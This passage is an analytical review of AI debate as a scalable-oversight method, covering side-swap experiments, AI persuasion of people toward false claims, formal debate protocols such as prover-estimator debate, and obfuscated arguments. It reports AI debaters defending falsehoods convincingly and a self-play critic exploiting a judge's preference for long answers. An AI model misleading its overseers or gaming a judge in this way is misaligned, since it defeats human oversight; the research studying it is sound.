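These thresholds are inferred from debates between equally matched debaters, and no weaker model argued for the correct answer in these experiments. The thresholds also combine very different questions. A judge who always finds the truth on half the questions and guesses on the rest is 75 percent accurate, which gives a lead of about 191 points. But there may be no strength gap large enough to change the verdict on the first half, while even a tiny gap could change it on the second.

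Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their verdicts. When a panel's members were alike, outnumbered judges with the correct answer gave it up more often than outnumbered judges with the wrong answer switched to the correct one. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. These results concern persuasion among judges, not debaters, but they are a reason not to assume that a correct position always has an edge when the two sides are equally able.

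### Persuasion without an opponent

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined when such an edge appears. Each participant talked to only one adviser, so the experiments are not debates. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

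In the first experiment, the researchers tested persuasion on questions where participants had little confidence. GPT-4.5 persuaded them 76 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 82 percent when it argued for a falsehood. Chance could easily explain this difference, so the experiment did not detect any persuasive advantage for the truth on these questions.

True claims did have an advantage when participants were confident in their initial answer. From all four experiments, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant and the participant could not tell from its track record whether it was telling the truth. True claims were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than false ones for participants who were 50 percent confident, but about 17 points more persuasive for those who were 90 percent confident.

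Almost all of this came from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent, the adviser's predicted success in talking them out of the correct answer fell from 82 to 60 percent. Among people who started with the wrong answer, predicted success fell only from 83 to 77 percent. Listeners' existing knowledge therefore mainly protected the truth. This fits the results on mathematics and logic, where judges could often find the correct answer without the debaters' help.

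The fourth experiment comes closer to a strength swap, because it compared AI advisers with human ones. Across all the conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83 percent of the time and with human persuaders 65 percent of the time. On the final question, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, the results were:

| Persuader | Argues for the truth | Argues for a falsehood |
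|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
| Human | 65% | 33% |

The table shows that GPT-5 was almost as persuasive with a false claim as people were with a true one, so a gap in persuasive skill can cancel most of the benefit of being right. But these were separate conversations, and a debate between the two might not end in a draw. A human opponent might expose GPT-5's false statements, or GPT-5 might explain away the human's true ones.

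### Poorly defended wrong answers

All these leads for the correct answer could be inflated if debaters are bad at defending wrong ones. Khan and colleagues point out that if a model always conceded when it had to defend the wrong answer, the judge would be 100 percent accurate and the method would still be useless. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* warns that honesty training may have made its debaters worse at defending wrong answers, and suggests repeating the experiments with models trained for helpfulness but not for honesty.

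In experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers conceded in 8 percent of conversations when defending a false claim, but in only one of 1,467 when defending a true one. Nearly half of the concessions involved a single question, which asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its tenth-day size. The correct answer is day nine, and advisers told to argue for day five conceded 54 percent of the time. When the researchers excluded all conversations with concessions, the overall advantage of true claims fell just short of statistical significance, but the effect of the listener's confidence remained.

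Newer models may concede less often. GPT-5 did not concede once in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused the most trouble. The lead that correct answers had in experiments from 2023 and 2024 may therefore have shrunk as models became better at following instructions to argue for a falsehood.

Belief seems to matter for people too. In the fourth experiment, human persuaders who argued for a false answer succeeded 43 percent of the time if they had initially chosen that answer, and 26 percent if they had chosen the correct one. The samples are small, but people may argue less well for a claim they know is false. A strong debater without this handicap would more often beat a weaker opponent who defends the truth, so the losses in Khan's tournament may understate those that a debater more willing to lie could cause.

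Some evidence also suggests that the lead is not just an effect of half-hearted lying. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* summarises earlier experiments in which debate helped judges when skilled people argued both sides, but not when GPT-4 took their place. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded their debaters for convincing the judge whichever answer they defended, and accuracy still rose. However, their debater was a small model with only a few rounds of training, and its opponent in those debates had received the same training.

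## Results on moral and policy questions

In debates on a moral dilemma, an experimenter can check whether the same position keeps winning, even though nobody can check whether it is the right one. None of the experiments in this section were designed to test this. The researchers were studying how a model's beliefs affect its debating, whether judges stay neutral on contested questions, or how models compare with each other and with people. But some of them had the debaters swap sides to make the contest fair, so their verdicts can be sorted by position to give a swap test.

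The most useful data come from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which reports two results that seem to conflict. On an average question, the judge chose the same position in 84.5 percent of verdicts, yet one of the four debaters, which argued both sides equally often, won about 70 percent of its debates.

### Four debaters, one judge, 145 scenarios

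The researchers began with 300 questions. Two hundred came from MoralChoice, a collection of scenarios in which a person must choose between two actions. Fifty were moral dilemmas from cognitive science papers, and 50 were contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question repeatedly, and the researchers treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

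The same four models then debated each other in six pairs, with each side giving three speeches of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates and had to choose one of the two positions. The simultaneous debates covered both side assignments and both orders, so it gave 24 verdicts per scenario and 3,480 in all.

Agreement is the share of the 24 verdicts that went to whichever position won more of them. It averaged 84.5 percent, or about 20 of 24 verdicts. A judge who always picked the better debater would score exactly 50 percent, because each debater argues each position equally often. Coin tosses would score about 58 percent, because chance nearly always gives one position a few extra verdicts. The judge was much steadier than either baseline, although the 24 verdicts were not unanimous on any of the 145 scenarios.

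The debaters differed widely in strength. With results averaged over sides, o3 beat Gemini in 80 percent of their debates, GPT-4o in 69 percent and Claude in 61 percent. Its Elo rating was 110.7, against 12.9 for Claude, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini. In the sequential debates, though, Gemini rated slightly above GPT-4o.

### Why both results can be true

Debates between o3 and Gemini produced four verdicts on each scenario. Suppose the same position won all four on 40 percent of scenarios, and o3 won all four, from both sides, on the other 60 percent. o3 would win half of the verdicts in the first group and all of them in the second, for a win rate of 20 + 60 = 80 percent. Agreement would be 100 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second, for a weighted average of 40 + 30 = 70 percent.

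No other pattern of verdicts could combine an 80 percent win rate with more agreement than this. If one position always won, each debater would win exactly half of the time, so a debater can get ahead only through verdicts that go against the usual position. If W is the stronger debater's side-averaged win rate, agreement for that pairing can be at most 1.5 − W. Applied to the published win rates, this gives:

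| Pairing, stronger debater first | Stronger debater's win rate | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 70% |
| o3 and GPT-4o | 69% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 87% |
| o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | 56% | 94% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 94% |

The last column averages 85.8 percent, and the observed agreement was 84.5 percent. So the judge was almost as consistent about positions as it could have been given these win rates.

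The small difference between those two figures also indicates what caused the departures. About 540 of the 3,480 verdicts went against the usual position. If they had been random, the weaker debater would have won about as many of them as the stronger. But random departures lower agreement without raising anybody's win rate, and there is room for very few of them between 84.5 and 85.8 percent. The stronger debater must have won roughly 95 percent of the departures. Carro and colleagues did not rerun the simultaneous debates with the same sides, so this is the nearest thing to a noise baseline for that format, and it suggests that little of the instability was noise. (The calculation assumes that the win rates and the agreement figure summarise the same verdicts.)

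The researchers concluded that the verdicts were "only minimally affected by variation in debater identity." That fairly describes the average over all six pairings, three of which were fairly close contests, but it poorly describes o3 against Gemini. A side-averaged win rate of 80 percent for o3 implies a margin shift of 60 percentage points, since the shift is 2W − 1. Even if the position the judge usually preferred won every debate in which o3 defended it, it can have won at most 40 percent of those in which Gemini, which was badly outmatched, defended it against o3.

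When GPT-4o argued the usual position against o3, that position won at most 62 percent of debates, and the overall agreement figure implies that it won at least half. The gap in debater strength needed to cancel the position's average advantage was therefore between 146 points (o3 over GPT-4o) and 199 points (o3 over Gemini). This flip threshold is rough because it averages over scenarios whose individual thresholds may have been very different.

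The choice of statistic also affects how stable the judge appears. The verdicts that show 84.5 percent agreement have a flip rate of between 28 and 31 percent, averaged over the six pairings. A departure weighs twice as much in the flip rate because it is counted as a share of matched pairs rather than of individual verdicts. The flip rate in Moniri and colleagues' tournament was 48 percent, but their strongest and weakest debaters were much further apart, and their judge was a different model.

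### What the ties conceal

Carro and colleagues dropped ties before testing whether the debaters differed in strength. In the simultaneous debates, they scored each pair of models on each scenario by the share of the four verdicts that the first model, A, won. This table gives the winning positions in four possible cases:

| A defends X, two orders | A defends Y, two orders | A's score | What happened |
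|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | X, X | 0.5 | The same position won throughout |
| X, Y | X, Y | 0.5 | The verdict changed with the order, or by chance |
| X, X | Y, X | 0.75 | A won three of the four |
| X, X | Y, Y | 1 | A won from both sides |

A score of 0.5 is a tie between the debaters, which the judge can produce in two opposite ways. The verdict is completely stable in the first row and completely unstable in the second, where the changes are unrelated to which model argued for which position. Because overall agreement is high, most ties must have been of the first kind. The significance test leaves out ties, so it mainly excludes scenarios where the position decided the outcome. All six pairings differ significantly on the remaining scenarios.

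The 185 trials left in the test are 21 percent of the 870 combinations of pairing and scenario, assuming that the test began with all of them. "Decisive" probably meant winning all four verdicts, as in the last row, so three-to-one results were excluded along with ties. The other 685 can't all have been ties if the published win rates count a tie as half a win, as the Elo ratings do. To reach 80 percent against Gemini, o3 would need a score other than 0.5 on at least 87 scenarios, and all six win rates together would require about 247 such scores, more than the 185 trials that remained. If "decisive" did mean winning all four verdicts, swapping the debaters completely reversed the verdict, in both orders, in about a fifth of the contests.

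The sequential debates produced more decisive trials (358), although the judge was slightly more consistent, with 85.9 percent agreement. But in that format the models sometimes kept the same positions in both debates, so a model could win twice without any change in which side won. Only about 245 of the 1,740 sequential verdicts went against the usual position. At least 113 of the 358 double wins, nearly a third, must therefore have come from pairs of debates in which the models kept their positions, and these were not flips.

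### The judge's prior and the merits

Carro and colleagues attribute much of the stability to the judge's prior, but they inferred that prior from the agreement instead of measuring it. Agreement would be just as high if the judge had no prior opinion and one position was easier to argue for.

Their consultancy results provide better evidence. Each of the four models argued alone for each position and answered the judge's questions, which gave eight verdicts per scenario. Agreement was lower than in debate, at 77.7 percent. The real drop is larger than it looks, because a judge choosing at random would score about 64 percent over eight verdicts. In half of the sessions, the consultant argued against the position the judge usually chose. Even if every verdict against the judge's usual choice came from those sessions, the consultants would have persuaded the judge in only about 45 percent of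 them. So in most sessions where the judge heard a case only for the less favoured position, it still chose the other one, which suggests that the judge supplied the case for that position itself.

A prior of this kind needn't be a prejudice, because nearly everyone would agree on the answers to many of the 145 scenarios. Examples include whether a personal trainer should exaggerate her certifications, whether a judge should take a bribe, and whether to mock a stranger who can't reach the top shelf. Others are harder, such as whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation that the patient's insurance won't cover if the doctor must pay for the supplies. The paper reports agreement for the whole set and does not separate the easy scenarios from the hard ones.

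The selection of scenarios probably raised agreement further. A model is more likely to change its answer after a rewording when the question is close, so discarding the questions where the answer changed would tend to leave the clearer ones. On immigration policy, where informed people disagree, the position effect could be much smaller, and a gap like the one between o3 and GPT-4o might reverse it.

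To separate the judge's prior from the effect of the debate, an experimenter would have to measure the prior before the judge reads any arguments. Carro and colleagues did this in their 2026 follow-up, but on questions with known answers. For moral scenarios, the judge could first answer each question several times without a debate. The experimenter could then compare how often each position won with how strongly the judge favoured it at the start.

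### Debaters who believe their own side

The 2025 experiments mainly tested whether models argue better for what they believe. Irving and colleagues assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but Carro and colleagues point out that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. A debater who sincerely holds a mistaken view could defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the truth. Moral questions have no answer key, so only the debater's belief could make its speech a lie.

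Each model received two ratings, one for debates in which it argued for its measured belief and one for debates in which it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their beliefs. In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were almost equally strong when arguing for their beliefs, and o3 led overall because its rating dropped less when it argued against them.

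The models' beliefs seem to have been steady. The researchers measured this with entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a model's answers in category i: one action, the other action, or a refusal to choose. Entropy is zero when a model always gives the same answer and about 1.10 when its answers are spread evenly over the three categories. Average entropy ranged from 0.011 to 0.021. But the prompt told the models to take a clear stance and not to be neutral, so a consistent answer could reflect either a slight preference or a conviction.

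A more serious problem is that the models' beliefs overlapped. For instance, when keeping a promise conflicted with obeying the law, the models consistently put the law first. If both debaters and the judge share a view, a debater arguing for its belief is also arguing for the position the judge prefers. Suppose that believing a position gives a debater no advantage, and that the judge picks the shared view 85 percent of the time. Models would still win 85 percent of their debates when they argued for their beliefs and 15 percent when they argued against them, a difference of about 300 rating points due entirely to a position effect.

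The position may not explain the whole difference between the two ratings. If it did, the difference should be similar for every model, but in the sequential debates GPT-4o's rating dropped much more than Gemini's when the models argued against their beliefs. That could mean GPT-4o is bad at defending views it rejects, or that its beliefs matched the judge's more often.

Scenarios on which the debaters disagree would help settle this. If o3 believes X and GPT-4o believes Y, the experimenter could have each argue for X against the same third model, and then for Y. The judge's preference for X would help both equally in the first comparison. If o3's advantage over GPT-4o were larger when they argued for X than when they argued for Y, the debaters' beliefs would be the likely reason.

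Another of their findings makes it harder to accept that the advantage comes purely from belief. The researchers took individual speeches out of the debates and asked GPT-5-chat to compare speeches for and against a model's belief, drawn from the same model and scenario, without telling it which was which. Although the models won more debates when arguing for their beliefs, GPT-5-chat preferred the speeches against those beliefs on clarity, relevance and use of evidence.

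The researchers suggest that lying takes effort, at least in people, and leads to more elaborate stories that may come across as better arguments. A simpler explanation is that the less popular position needs more support. An advocate of bribery has to explain a great deal, while an opponent can rely on what the judge already thinks. Debaters on the less popular side would then give better speeches but lose more often. Some of the conflict between the speech ratings and the verdicts may also come from differences between the judges or their tasks, since GPT-5-chat rated single speeches and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whole debates.

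### Judges that take sides where people split

The bribery scenario has an obvious answer, so a judge's firm preference there is not concerning. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* looked for preferences on questions where people disagree. Its roughly 900 questions include moral dilemmas, matters of taste, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies. Where data on people's answers existed, the researchers mostly kept questions on which no answer had more than 70 percent support.

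The study tested five models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B). A model could give a neutral response by calling a question debatable when it answered directly, or by declaring a tie when it judged a debate. On political and other controversial questions, the share of neutral responses was 35 to 75 percentage points lower when the models judged debates than when they answered directly. On moral dilemmas, it was 3 to 67 points lower.

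This complicates the measurement of a judge's prior. If the judge answers "debatable" when asked for its opinion, an experimenter may conclude that it has no leaning, even though it will favour one position when it has to choose. The question asked before the debate should therefore offer the same options as the verdict. Asking the judge to rate answers without arguments does not work either. When the researchers replaced the arguments with a single word, such as "yes" or "no", GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores and hardly distinguished between them.

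The researchers describe several recurring preferences in the judges' explanations. The models often reasoned about moral dilemmas by counting lives saved. When the scientific evidence was mixed, as on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, they tended to answer no. They appealed to constitutional precedent on whether children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants should be citizens. These observations come from reading transcripts and have no win rates attached, but such preferences would appear in a side swap as a position effect. In a debate on immigration policy, the side that can cite an established legal rule might start with an advantage regardless of which debater argues for that side.

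One experiment varied the debaters and the judge independently. Each of the five models debated a copy of itself, and each of the five judged all the debates. The table gives the share of ties, as a range over the five debating models:

| Judge | Share of debates called a tie |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8–11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20–27% |
| Mistral 7B | 32–38% |
| GPT-4o | 33–40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–65% |

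The tie rate depended heavily on the judge and very little on the debaters. The researchers conclude that judges maintain their initial stance whoever is debating. That conclusion is too strong, because the figures show how often a judge took a side, not which side it took. A judge could name a winner in 90 percent of debates between two copies of GPT-4o and 90 percent of debates between two copies of Mistral, yet favour opposite positions in the two sets. Both debaters were also the same model in every debate, so neither side had a stronger advocate. To test whether the verdict follows the position or the debater, the researchers would have to sort the same results by winning position and add debates between different models.

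Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most decisive judge in the table, also judged the debates of Carro and colleagues. Their prompt did not allow ties, so the judge had to choose X or Y even in close scenarios. Under that rule, a slight but consistent leaning looks like strong agreement. If ties had been allowed, a judge like Llama 3.1 8B might have called many of the same debates even, and the agreement figure would then have covered far fewer verdicts.

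*Arbiters of Ambivalence* also compared the models' judgments with the spread of human answers to questions involving moral, causal and linguistic ambiguity. The more consistently a judge took one side, the less its verdicts resembled the human split. For example, if 55 percent of people favour a points system and 45 percent favour employer sponsorship, a judge that picks the points system in every debate is perfectly consistent, but its verdicts don't show that people are almost evenly divided.

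### A motion that one model won from both sides

Newer models have also produced complete reversals. The LLM Debate Benchmark had collected 1,569 side-swapped matchups by mid-2026. In one of them, on a motion about location data, GPT-5.4 won from both sides, so anyone using the two debates for advice on data policy would have received opposite recommendations. This is only one example of a debater effect, and estimating how often the effect occurs would require the win rates of each side of each motion across many pairs of models.

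### Human audiences

The debater might sway human judges more or less than it sways a language model judge. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) staged 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side proposes a motion and the other opposes it. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, debated 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five people rated it without knowing which side was the machine.

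The experiment was designed to compare a model with people, and the model won 51.2 percent of the time. Even if the 500 ratings were independent, the margin of error would be more than 4 percentage points, so this result is indistinguishable from an even contest. The raters scored the model higher than the human debaters on presentation, including clarity and confidence, but scored the two about equally on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. An overall win rate near one half could come from a judge who responds only to the motion, or from one who responds only to the debaters if the debaters are equally good.

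The raters also stated their view of the motion before and after the debate, which is more useful here than the win rate. Their views tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, whether that side was the model or a person, so the verdicts weren't just restatements of their initial views. But either the case or the debater arguing it could have moved them. It's also unclear whether the raters changed their minds because one side had won, or named a side the winner because it had changed their minds.

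Stronger evidence that people's views on policy depend on who is persuading them comes from one-sided conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a persuader arguing for that stance, and rated their agreement again. The persuader was an AI model, an ordinary member of the public or a competitive debater. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

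Compared with a neutral chat about something else, ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI models by about 13. The models beat the debaters on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader, so for a sizeable minority, support for a policy depended on who had argued for it.

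That resembles a margin shift, but for one position only. Nobody argued for the opposite stance, so the experiment can't show whether the AI models would have had the same lead arguing the other side, or how much of the effect an opponent would have cancelled. The AI models' lead was 3.7 points among people who already agreed with the stance and 8.7 points among people who were less favourable. The researchers note that people who already agreed may have had less room to move further towards the stance.

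Much of the difference came from the amount of text. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered almost at once, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second study, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI models to human length and speed, and the models' lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Debate experiments usually give both sides the same word limit, which should remove this advantage but does not make the debaters equal. The four models that debated the moral scenarios all had about 200 words per speech, and o3 still won four out of five debates against Gemini.

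## What it means when the verdict follows the stronger debater

If A wins the immigration debate from both sides, at least one debate left the judge with the wrong level of confidence, but the flip alone doesn't show that the protocol tracks persuasion. Suppose the judge ends the first debate 88 percent confident in the points system and the second only 38 percent confident. These figures are 50 points apart, so at least one must be 25 points or more away from the confidence the full case would justify. We can work this out without knowing the right answer, and it is a good reason not to act on either debate alone.

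Claiming that the protocol tracks persuasion means attributing the flip to something other than the merits of A's case, such as a confident tone, a large number of claims or a falsehood that B failed to rebut. Before making that claim, we need to rule out several less damning explanations.

### Other explanations of a flip

Chance is the easiest explanation to test, because the experimenter already has a noise baseline from debates between identical copies. One hypothesis is that position X wins 70 percent of debates whoever argues for it. Another is that X wins 91 percent when debater A argues for it and 33 percent when debater B does. The probability that A wins from both sides is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percent, under the first hypothesis and 0.91 × 0.67, or 61 percent, under the second. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be about 74 percent confident in the second after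 seeing A win from both sides once, and about 96 percent confident after seeing it three times in a row.

Kovařík and Carey note that a losing debater may muddle the debate on purpose, since extra randomness helps whoever is behind. Lopsided debates may therefore be noisier than the even ones in the baseline.

The two positions may also be about equally good. A slight advantage in debating strength then decides the debate, and the flip does little harm because either policy would be a reasonable choice. But a judge who cannot follow the arguments will also show no steady preference between positions, on any question. The experimenter can tell these cases apart by giving the same debaters some questions with an obvious answer, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe. If A wins those from both sides too, the flip on immigration probably didn't happen just because the positions were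 about equally good.

Another possibility is that the strength gap between the debaters was larger than any planned use would involve. In Moniri and colleagues' tournament, swapping GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b changed the winner on 24 of 25 topics, but nobody would pair those two models to get advice. Such a flip matters little to a government whose candidate models differ by much less than the flip threshold. The government should be careful about what it counts as planned use, though, because if a ministry and an industry group each bring their own debater, the richer one can pay for a better model or more preparation.

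Finally, the weaker debater may have missed the decisive argument. In that case, the judge decides sensibly given the arguments she reads, and the fault is the debater's.

### Skill at finding good reasons

A defender of debate can take this last explanation further and argue that verdicts should depend on debater strength, because part of being a good debater is finding true and relevant considerations. Reedi and colleagues similarly expect that letting the judge see only the transcript makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill.

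Kovařík and Carey's model of debates with independent evidence makes the defence precise. The debaters reveal only true facts, each fact shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up:

final log-odds of X = p₀ + (evidence revealed for X) − (evidence revealed for Y),

where p₀ is the judge's prior. In the original model both debaters pick the strongest facts available. Suppose instead that A finds all the evidence for whichever side it argues and B finds only half. The evidence for the points system adds up to 3, the evidence for employer sponsorship adds up to 2, and the judge starts out neutral.

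| Argues for X | Argues for Y | Final log-odds of X | Judge's confidence in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 − 2 = 1 | 73% |
| A | B | 3 − 1 = 2 | 88% |
| B | A | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 38% |
| B | B | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 62% |

The side swap flips the verdict even though nobody lies and the judge weighs every fact correctly. Her one mistake is to ignore that advocates select their evidence. A judge who knew that B was the weaker debater could allow for what B had probably missed.

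The critic replies that skill of this kind should help the better-supported side more, and in the table it does. Replacing B with A adds 1.5 for the points system but only 1 for employer sponsorship, so the points system's lead between equal debaters doubles from 0.5 to 1. If skill were merely charm, it would help both sides equally and the lead would not change. The growing correct-answer advantage in Khan and colleagues' tournament fits the defence, but later experiments on questions without a hidden text found no clear growth. None of the experiments on moral and policy questions made this comparison.

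The reply also needs a qualification, because the side with more total support can lose a short debate. For example, the case for the points system might consist of ten facts worth 0.4 each, and the case for employer sponsorship of three facts worth 1 each. The points system has more support, 4 against 3. But if each side has room for only three facts, two perfect debaters leave the judge's log-odds at 1.2 − 3 = −1.8, and employer sponsorship wins. Kovařík and Carey show that the judge's final log-odds are off by the difference between the total weights of the evidence each side left out, which is 2.8 here.

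More skill makes this problem worse. Employer sponsorship leads by 0.6 if each debater finds only one fact, and by 1.8 if each finds three. So a lead that grows with skill may belong to the side with the best few arguments, and longer debates would show whether it does.

### Rules that let a weaker honest debater win

Theorists have looked for rules under which an honest debater wins however strong the opponent is. In their protocols one debater, Alice, defends an answer and the other, Bob, disputes it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set two conditions for a yes-or-no question:

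- **Completeness:** if the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the correct answer is no, an honest Bob holds Alice's chance of convincing the judge to s or less, whatever she does.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. The honest debater's computing time may grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, while a dishonest opponent may compute without limit. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because the judge also does very little work. Under such a protocol, a dishonest debater could not make the wrong answer win most of the time, however much extra computing power it had.

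In one version of debate, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by working through the steps himself. However capable Bob is, he can't find a wrong step if every step is right.

Another version allows for human raters who disagree. In one example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because she predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters examine that study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them find such a flaw. The guarantee is weaker, with c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, but the designer can strengthen it by repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome.

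The drawback is that Alice must write out an argument that a person could check in full, even though nobody does. The original proposal avoided this by having Alice divide her claim into sub-claims and defend only the one that Bob challenges. But this allows a trick that theorists call an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but neither can find a factor, so Bob doesn't know which range to challenge.

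Bob has an easier job in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), where he only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and she earns a reward only if she is right. With ten ranges, Bob can give each a 10 percent chance of containing a factor. Alice can't locate the factor either, so she can't exploit his uncertainty.

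An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins no matter how much compute Bob has. According to the paper, Bob needs "only slightly more compute" than a dishonest Alice to counter her. But the bound on his compute includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and 32,768 for five, so "slightly more" is accurate only when Alice splits her argument into very few parts at a time.

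Alice's argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims cannot overturn the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed. Bob can defeat a less stable argument even when it is correct. An earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability that undermined the main theorem. The protection against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so a particular verdict may still be wrong. Another limit is that Bob's winning strategy depends on the strategy Alice has chosen.

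*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes both of these limits. In its protocol, Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate moves on to that one. At the last level, a person checks the one remaining claim.

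Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support her, and the majority decides. If her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so one picked at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of being an error. With three such levels, Bob catches her in at least 1 run in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she is dishonest, and about 190 runs are enough to catch a false claim with 95 percent probability. Checking every claim at the bottom level would take 99³, or 970,299, checks.

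In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob's skill hardly matters, because he needs to understand how the argument fits together but not which part is false. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can need substantially fewer human checks on such arguments.

In all three protocols, however, an honest Alice must already have a good argument. If she is too weak to find one, she can lose even with the right answer. The theorems protect her against a more powerful opponent, but they don't rule out a missed argument as a cause of flips.

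### Why the guarantees do not reach value questions

The debates in swap tests are short exchanges of speeches, and no rule requires debaters to break their claims into steps that a person can check. A designer could add such rules, but defining "correct" would be harder.

These theories use human judgement as the standard of correctness. That makes sense for drafting laws and contracts, the example that opens the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. On immigration policy, though, people might still disagree after checking every step. The theorem for noisy judgement covers only questions on which the complete procedure would return yes more than two thirds of the time or less than one third. If careful reflection would favour the points system 55 percent of the time, the theorem guarantees neither debater a win.

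The protocol of Li and colleagues also requires a simple rule for combining the sub-claims, which everyone accepts before the debate. For the 99 papers, the rule is a majority vote. For immigration, it would have to set how much a migrant's gains count against the interests of people already in the country, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. If the considerations are almost balanced, say 50 against 49, Bob can show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive, and she loses whichever policy she defends. Swapping their positions would then flip the verdict every time, even between perfect debaters.

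Finally, this protocol treats the person's last check as correct by definition. If people made independent errors on 1 percent of these checks, an honest Alice would have about an 85 percent chance of losing at least once in 190 runs, and a single loss would no longer prove anything. People probably make errors more often than that when judging fairness, so the protocols are better suited to the factual parts of the question.

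### Imperfect debaters and judges who do not check

Outside the theorems, Kovařík and Carey expect to see "stronger debaters win even in situations that advantage their weaker opponent." They compare this with Go, where a strong player can beat a weak one from a losing position. Such a win doesn't show that the position was good. To find that out, two equally strong players would have to play on from it, which is the reason for running strong/strong debates. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling unequal skill by giving the same debating program different amounts of computation, much as best-of-N sampling does.

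But a debater, unlike a Go player, might win by sounding confident. Some of the judges tested by Elasky and colleagues would make this easier, because they sometimes summarised the speeches without working through the problem themselves. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges checked the problem in 78 to 100 percent of the correct verdicts reviewed. In the other two, they checked less often once a critic had joined the debate. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B usually reported the criticism without checking it, and the share of its reviewed verdicts in which it checked the problem fell from 67–82 percent without a critic to 16–31 percent with one.

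A judge who does this has to rely mostly on how credible each debater sounds, so a fluent debater would have an advantage. The experiments do not show that advantage directly. The two judges that checked less were about as accurate with a critic as without one, and their critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers. The critics could also agree with the proposed answer, so there were no assigned sides to swap. The problem may be worse on policy questions, because a judge can't test a claim about the labour market the way it can trace a computer program by hand.

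The same experiments also give some support to the defence of skill. When judges did check, their scores for telling right answers from wrong ones were within 3 points of the critic's. A better critic would probably have led to better verdicts, and nobody should object to verdicts that depend on a debater's strength in that way.

### Whether self-play solves the problem

A developer can address the worry about unequal debaters by having a model debate itself. The verdict then cannot depend on which company's model argued which side, but the two sides may still differ in strength.

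Kenton and colleagues trained a single model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. In early runs without word limits, the critic's speeches grew much longer and it began winning on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Both players had the same weights, but the critic's role offered a better opportunity to exploit the judge. Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance, though the researchers note that the limit also keeps the critic from making more detailed and nuanced points.

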